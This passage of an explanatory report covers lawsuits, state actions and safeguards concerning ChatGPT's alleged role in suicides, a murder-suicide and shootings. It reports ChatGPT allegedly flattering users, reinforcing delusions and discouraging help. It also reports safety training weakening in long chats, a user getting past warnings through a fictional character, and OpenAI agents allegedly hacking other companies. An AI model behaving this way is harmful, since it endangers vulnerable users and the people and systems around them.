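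Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that he said the company had ignored its two changes to the Model Spec and had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life".

Many of these claims can be true together. ChatGPT could have told Adam to seek help 100 times and also discouraged him from getting it, so the timing and context of those messages matter more than their number. OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is weaker, because the company can hardly call conversations about suicide unforeseeable misuse when its own Model Spec includes instructions for handling them. Adam's history and his other sources of information are more important, because they bear on whether he would have died if he had not used ChatGPT.

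### Seven more suits and the first homicide case

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. The other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, are suing over psychological harm they say they suffered. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs in all seven suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". OpenAI said it would approach these cases as it had the earlier one, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect it to raise the same defences in all of them.

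The suits include claims of assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, which sound like criminal charges. These claims probably reflect negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can count as negligence in a civil case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' count that four of the first eight cases use the doctrine.

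These suits also broaden the dispute beyond children. Six of the seven users were adults, so protections for teenagers would not have covered them.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in the first case to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had killed her and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at Adams, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI's terms of use are unlikely to help it much, because Soelberg, not Adams, was the one using ChatGPT.

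Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court the same month, through its administrator, Emily Lyons. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court give way to a parallel state case. Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 and wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He doubted that the state case would settle the federal one, because a chatbot might encourage violence against someone else without encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other. Seeborg didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death, but the distinction means that evidence OpenAI knew about suicidal users may not be enough in a homicide case.

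Later suits concern mass shootings. Families of seven victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued in April, and people present at the attack filed 30 more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The families argue that OpenAI should have alerted the police to the alleged shooter. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A duty to report would require OpenAI to decide which private conversations to pass to the police, which is a much bigger step than training ChatGPT not to encourage a delusion.

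### One judge for the California cases

In November 2025 the lawyers behind the seven suits petitioned to coordinate them with Raine, under a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. Each case remains separate, but the plaintiffs can share the work of obtaining evidence, and OpenAI doesn't face contradictory rulings on the same model.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers 12 cases: the original eight and four later ones, including the Adams estate's. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, perhaps because the lawyers had listed another case that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

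OpenAI supported coordination and had separately asked for a pause. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, opposed coordination. Murphy didn't record their reasons, but coordination froze all twelve cases until a new judge took over, apart from some continuing talks about evidence. Raine was the oldest case and OpenAI had already answered it, so the family had the most progress to lose.

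Judge Ethan Schulman now presides. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, and the litigation could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Schulman then approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). One of the four is Rachel Lanier of the Lanier Law Firm, which counted 19 coordinated cases in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

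The number has probably grown since. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, 15, whose father lives in Lebanon. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have publicly ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in any of the coordinated cases, or to have set a trial date.

The two sides are likely to fight over evidence before any trial. National Law Review expects plaintiffs to seek internal safety evaluations, records of adversarial testing and messages about product plans. These documents could show how much OpenAI considered its own research on emotional reliance in its launch decisions. Its public statements leave this unclear.

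### The undecided legal questions

The closest comparison is Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Conway allowed much of the case to proceed and treated the chatbot as a product rather than speech, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). This was an early ruling by a trial court in another state, so California judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

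Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because strict liability generally applies to products and not to services. If a court found ChatGPT more like a service giving advice, the Raines could still argue negligence but would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes courts avoiding the abstract question and asking whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard. Memory that is on by default fits this approach well, as does a monitoring system that never ends a conversation. Sycophancy fits less well because it consists of what ChatGPT says.

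Causation may be the hardest question in the suicide cases. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which relieves others of liability. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but needn't be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves. They may even help the family, because he told ChatGPT about them, which made the danger easier to foresee. But conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which is why OpenAI stresses his history and the information he found elsewhere.

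*DelusionEval* found that models do worse in longer conversations, which makes the Raines' account more plausible, but research on chatbots can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

Free speech is another possible defence. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment rules out liability for allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Conway's decision to treat the chatbot as a product rather than speech went against that argument, at least at that early stage. In the Florida State litigation, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

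OpenAI's side has a serious point. A novel that portrays suicide sympathetically is protected speech, and making companies liable for any upsetting reply could lead chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide at all. But ChatGPT, unlike a novel, can respond to one person's messages for months and remember what that person confessed. The plaintiffs' strongest case probably rests on those features, and on OpenAI's failure to step in, rather than on individual sentences.

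Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' content, looks less promising for OpenAI. It protects a forum that hosts a stranger's post, but ChatGPT writes its own replies. OpenAI could argue that these replies count as someone else's content because they derive from other people's writing and the user's prompts. That argument would be especially hard to make about sycophancy, since OpenAI chose the reward signals that shaped how ChatGPT replies.

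## New safeguards and government scrutiny since August 2025

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI described in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) how ChatGPT was supposed to treat people in crisis. The company said it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and point to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the US. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) blocked replies that broke the rules. If a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers could ban the account or tell the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

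The company also admitted that these safeguards worked best in short exchanges. "As the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade," it wrote. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. That is close to what the Raines allege, and *DelusionEval* later measured a similar decline on real transcripts. OpenAI added that its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimated its severity. It didn't say when it had learned this, which matters for the later suits accusing it of hiding risks.

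OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT might respond badly to signs of mania. If someone who hadn't slept for two nights and felt invincible said they could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the idea by asking curious questions. OpenAI promised an update that would have ChatGPT explain the risks of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

### Switching models mid-conversation

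A week later, OpenAI previewed its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). When ChatGPT detected acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI argued that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

Testing began in late September, and users quickly noticed. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley said that the system routes each message separately, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked. Paying customers objected to getting a model they hadn't chosen and considered worse. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* relays one Reddit user's account of mentioning a plant that a storm had knocked over and getting the reply, "Just breathe. It's going to be okay.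 You're safe now."

A false alarm about a plant is harmless, but the complaint about choice has some merit. Someone attached to GPT-4o could find its manner changing in the middle of a painful conversation, with no explanation unless they asked. A visible label would have addressed much of that complaint. Routing also helps only if the system recognises the problem, which it might not have done from Allan Brooks's early messages because they were about mathematics.

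### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September. They start once a parent or teenager accepts the other's invitation to link accounts. ChatGPT then reduces graphic content, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material about viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals on the teenager's account. Only the parent can turn this filter off. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, disable voice, memory or image generation, and keep their child's chats out of training. The memory setting may be the most useful of these, given the concern that memory carries a harmful conversation into the next chat.

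Thurrott notes that parents can't read the conversations. But if OpenAI's systems detect possible signs that a teenager is thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If it sees acute distress, it contacts the parents by email, text and phone notification. OpenAI was also working out when to call the emergency services, for instance when it saw an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. This was a big change from its position a month earlier.

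The alerts reduce teenagers' privacy. A reviewer may read messages a teenager thought were private, and an alert could make things worse for a child whose parents are the source of the distress. OpenAI answered that it would share only what parents or emergency responders needed, and that an occasional false alarm was better than staying silent. It wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. That is easy to defend when a life is in danger, but harder when a message is ambiguous, as those that reviewers see often will be. The launch post did not estimate how often reviewers would be wrong.

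Teenagers can easily avoid the parental controls. They can decline the invitation or unlink their account later, although OpenAI then notifies the parent. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who tested the controls that autumn, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. His test conversations about self-harm triggered an alert, but it took about 24 hours to arrive. OpenAI had conceded at launch that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and recommended that parents also talk to their children.

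### Age prediction and protections for adults

Age prediction is meant to cover teenagers whose parents have not set up parental controls. ChatGPT estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as how and when they use their account. It automatically applies the teenage settings if the person appears to be under 18 or the estimate is uncertain. OpenAI began rolling this out in January 2026, with a way for misclassified adults to prove their age.

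If such a system wrongly classified one adult in 50 as a minor, a service with 500 million adult users would put 10 million of them in the teenage version until they proved their age. A more lenient system would misclassify fewer adults but miss more children.

Sam Altman defended treating adults and teenagers differently in a September 2025 post. He argued that ChatGPT could help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but shouldn't discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing. That rule addresses one of OpenAI's arguments in the Raine case, that Adam got past ChatGPT's warnings by inventing a character.

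None of this protects adults. OpenAI's main addition for them came in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. People in the middle of a delusion have little reason to sign up, since they don't think anything is wrong, but someone with a history of mania could do so while well.

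The same month, OpenAI described safety summaries, notes that help the model recognise a risk that emerges only over time. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A wrong note about someone's state of mind could affect replies long after the original conversation.

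### The October 2025 study

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first figures on how many users show signs of distress and how well ChatGPT responds, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The report covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. It names no individual authors, but WIRED credited Vallone's model policy team with leading the work.

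For each area, the researchers wrote a detailed guide, called a taxonomy, describing the signs to look for and what good and bad replies look like. They used the guides to train the model and then to grade it. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, commenting on the approach or rating replies from different models. In one published example, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no outside force can steal thoughts. It then suggests a breathing exercise and asks whether the user could talk to a friend or doctor.

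OpenAI had put the improved model into ChatGPT on 3 October, according to OpenAI's technical addendum. The headline claim was a 65 to 80% cut in replies that fell short of its guidelines, but the study measured progress in three ways, and the results differ:

| Area | Estimated cut in real use, from August's GPT-5 | Cut according to clinicians, from GPT-4o | Automated test: share of good replies, August's GPT-5 to October's |
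|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians, who graded more than 1,800 replies, saw the smallest improvement. That is odd, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% cut would bring the total reduction to about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39%. Their conversations were deliberately difficult, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the clinicians' figure is the most trustworthy because they are outside experts, and it shows a real but more modest gain.

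The clinicians also disagreed with each other. Pairs of them reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77% of the time, about halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and perfect agreement. A score of 97% therefore means that the model follows OpenAI's guide, not that 97% of its replies would satisfy any given psychiatrist.

### Counting rare signs

OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added.

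These large numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. About one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this big will have many users at risk. Much still depends on ChatGPT's replies, because a failure in even 1% of the suicide-related cases would affect 12,000 people a week.

The estimates are also sensitive to small classifier errors. If 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that catches 90% of them will flag 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, that adds 999 people, so most of those flagged are false alarms. The classifier would then flag 0.16% of users, more than double the true rate. With a false alarm rate of 0.2%, it would flag 0.26%. OpenAI acknowledged this problem, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, and warned that its estimates might change materially.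 Checking a sample of flagged chats by hand would correct for false alarms, but finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder.

### What self-grading can show

OpenAI's test of two models against the same guide can show that the newer one follows it better, but not that the guide is right or that users who got better replies were better off afterwards. OpenAI had also trained the new model on the same guide, which makes a high score less impressive. The A/B test of the April 2025 update had a similar weakness.

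The reported cuts are also relative. A 65% cut could mean the failure rate fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate in real use. Steven Adler argued in the New York Times that the company should report its mental health figures regularly so the public could follow the trend.

Outside testing of the original GPT-5 had less favorable results. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had tested the model before the October update. Both points are fair, but OpenAI was already presenting GPT-5 as the safer model in August.

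### Letters, an inquiry and a Senate hearing

Official pressure began with letters from state attorneys general. On 25 August 2025, 44 of them warned a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Internal documents from Meta had prompted much of the concern. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed for its planned restructuring, wrote to OpenAI alone and cited deaths linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it later worked with both attorneys general on its parental controls.

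On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but such studies can provide evidence for later cases.

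Five days later Matthew Raine testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that ChatGPT had gone from helping with Adam's homework to becoming "a confidant and then a suicide coach". Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI, also testified. The same day, Altman published a post on teenagers' safety and OpenAI announced age prediction. OpenAI had promised stronger protections for teenagers before the hearing, so the timing shows only that it wanted to be seen acting.

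### California's two bills

New York enacted a law on AI companions in May 2025, which took effect that November. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users regularly that they are talking to an AI. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, took effect in January 2026 and adds specific protections for minors. Companies must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also guard against sexually explicit content and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break. People harmed by a breach of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because it defines a companion chatbot broadly as a system that gives humanlike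 responses and can meet a user's social needs.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and under this law each of those referrals would look like a success. The required protocol covers suicide and self-harm but not delusions, so it would have done little for Brooks.

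Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. SB 243 requires companies to follow certain procedures, but AB 1064 would have barred them from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom supported the aim but feared that the bill could unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether. That fear was realistic, because no current language model can be guaranteed never to fail. Two weeks after the veto, OpenAI reported that its improved model still failed 9% of the company's hardest self-harm tests. The bill's supporters could reply that a product that can't meet the standard shouldn't be available to children.

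### Florida sues first

State officials continued to press AI companies after California's law passed. In December 2025 a bipartisan group wrote to OpenAI and others demanding better quality control and safeguards for vulnerable users, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Kentucky sued Character.AI in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

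On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while "concealing serious risks" and suppressing internal warnings. According to Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*, the claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. OpenAI pointed to its parental tools and age prediction. It acknowledged that such measures could not undo a child's death but said it was "committed to getting this right", according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

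OpenAI tried to keep the case in federal court, away from a state jury, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). By then, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, days after the company filed to go public, according to Harvey (2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

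### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent, and say some of the guardrails are easy to bypass.

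This approach avoids much of the difficulty in the families' cases. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, while a state bringing a deception claim mainly has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces this approach to New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. But the eight states also allege a public nuisance, and for that claim they will need to prove harm to residents as well as misleading statements.

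The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised. Courts usually excuse vague praise, so an age rating or a specific pledge is better evidence than a general claim to be trustworthy. OpenAI can point out that it has publicly admitted since August 2025 that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. This helps its defence for the period after the admission, but the states will want to know how long it had known before then. Free speech is a weaker defence here than in the families' suits because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

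OpenAI responded that "no system can be perfect" and that it has age-specific protections many competitors lack. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. The company also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But an average reveals little about the heaviest users, whom most of these complaints describe.

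The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure such AI is aligned with human values, a demand that has little to do with teenagers' mental health. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, notes that the complaints also cover OpenAI agents that hacked other companies.

Politics may explain some of this breadth. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Texas's Ken Paxton filed a similar suit on 23 October while running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff (2026), *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). But James is a Democrat, and the 42-state investigation is too broad to dismiss as partisan. California also sued in November, though the introduction to its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,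 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, not mental health.

As of early December 2026, the suits by Florida, Texas and the eight states appear to be at an early stage, and no court seems to have ruled on whether OpenAI deceived the public.
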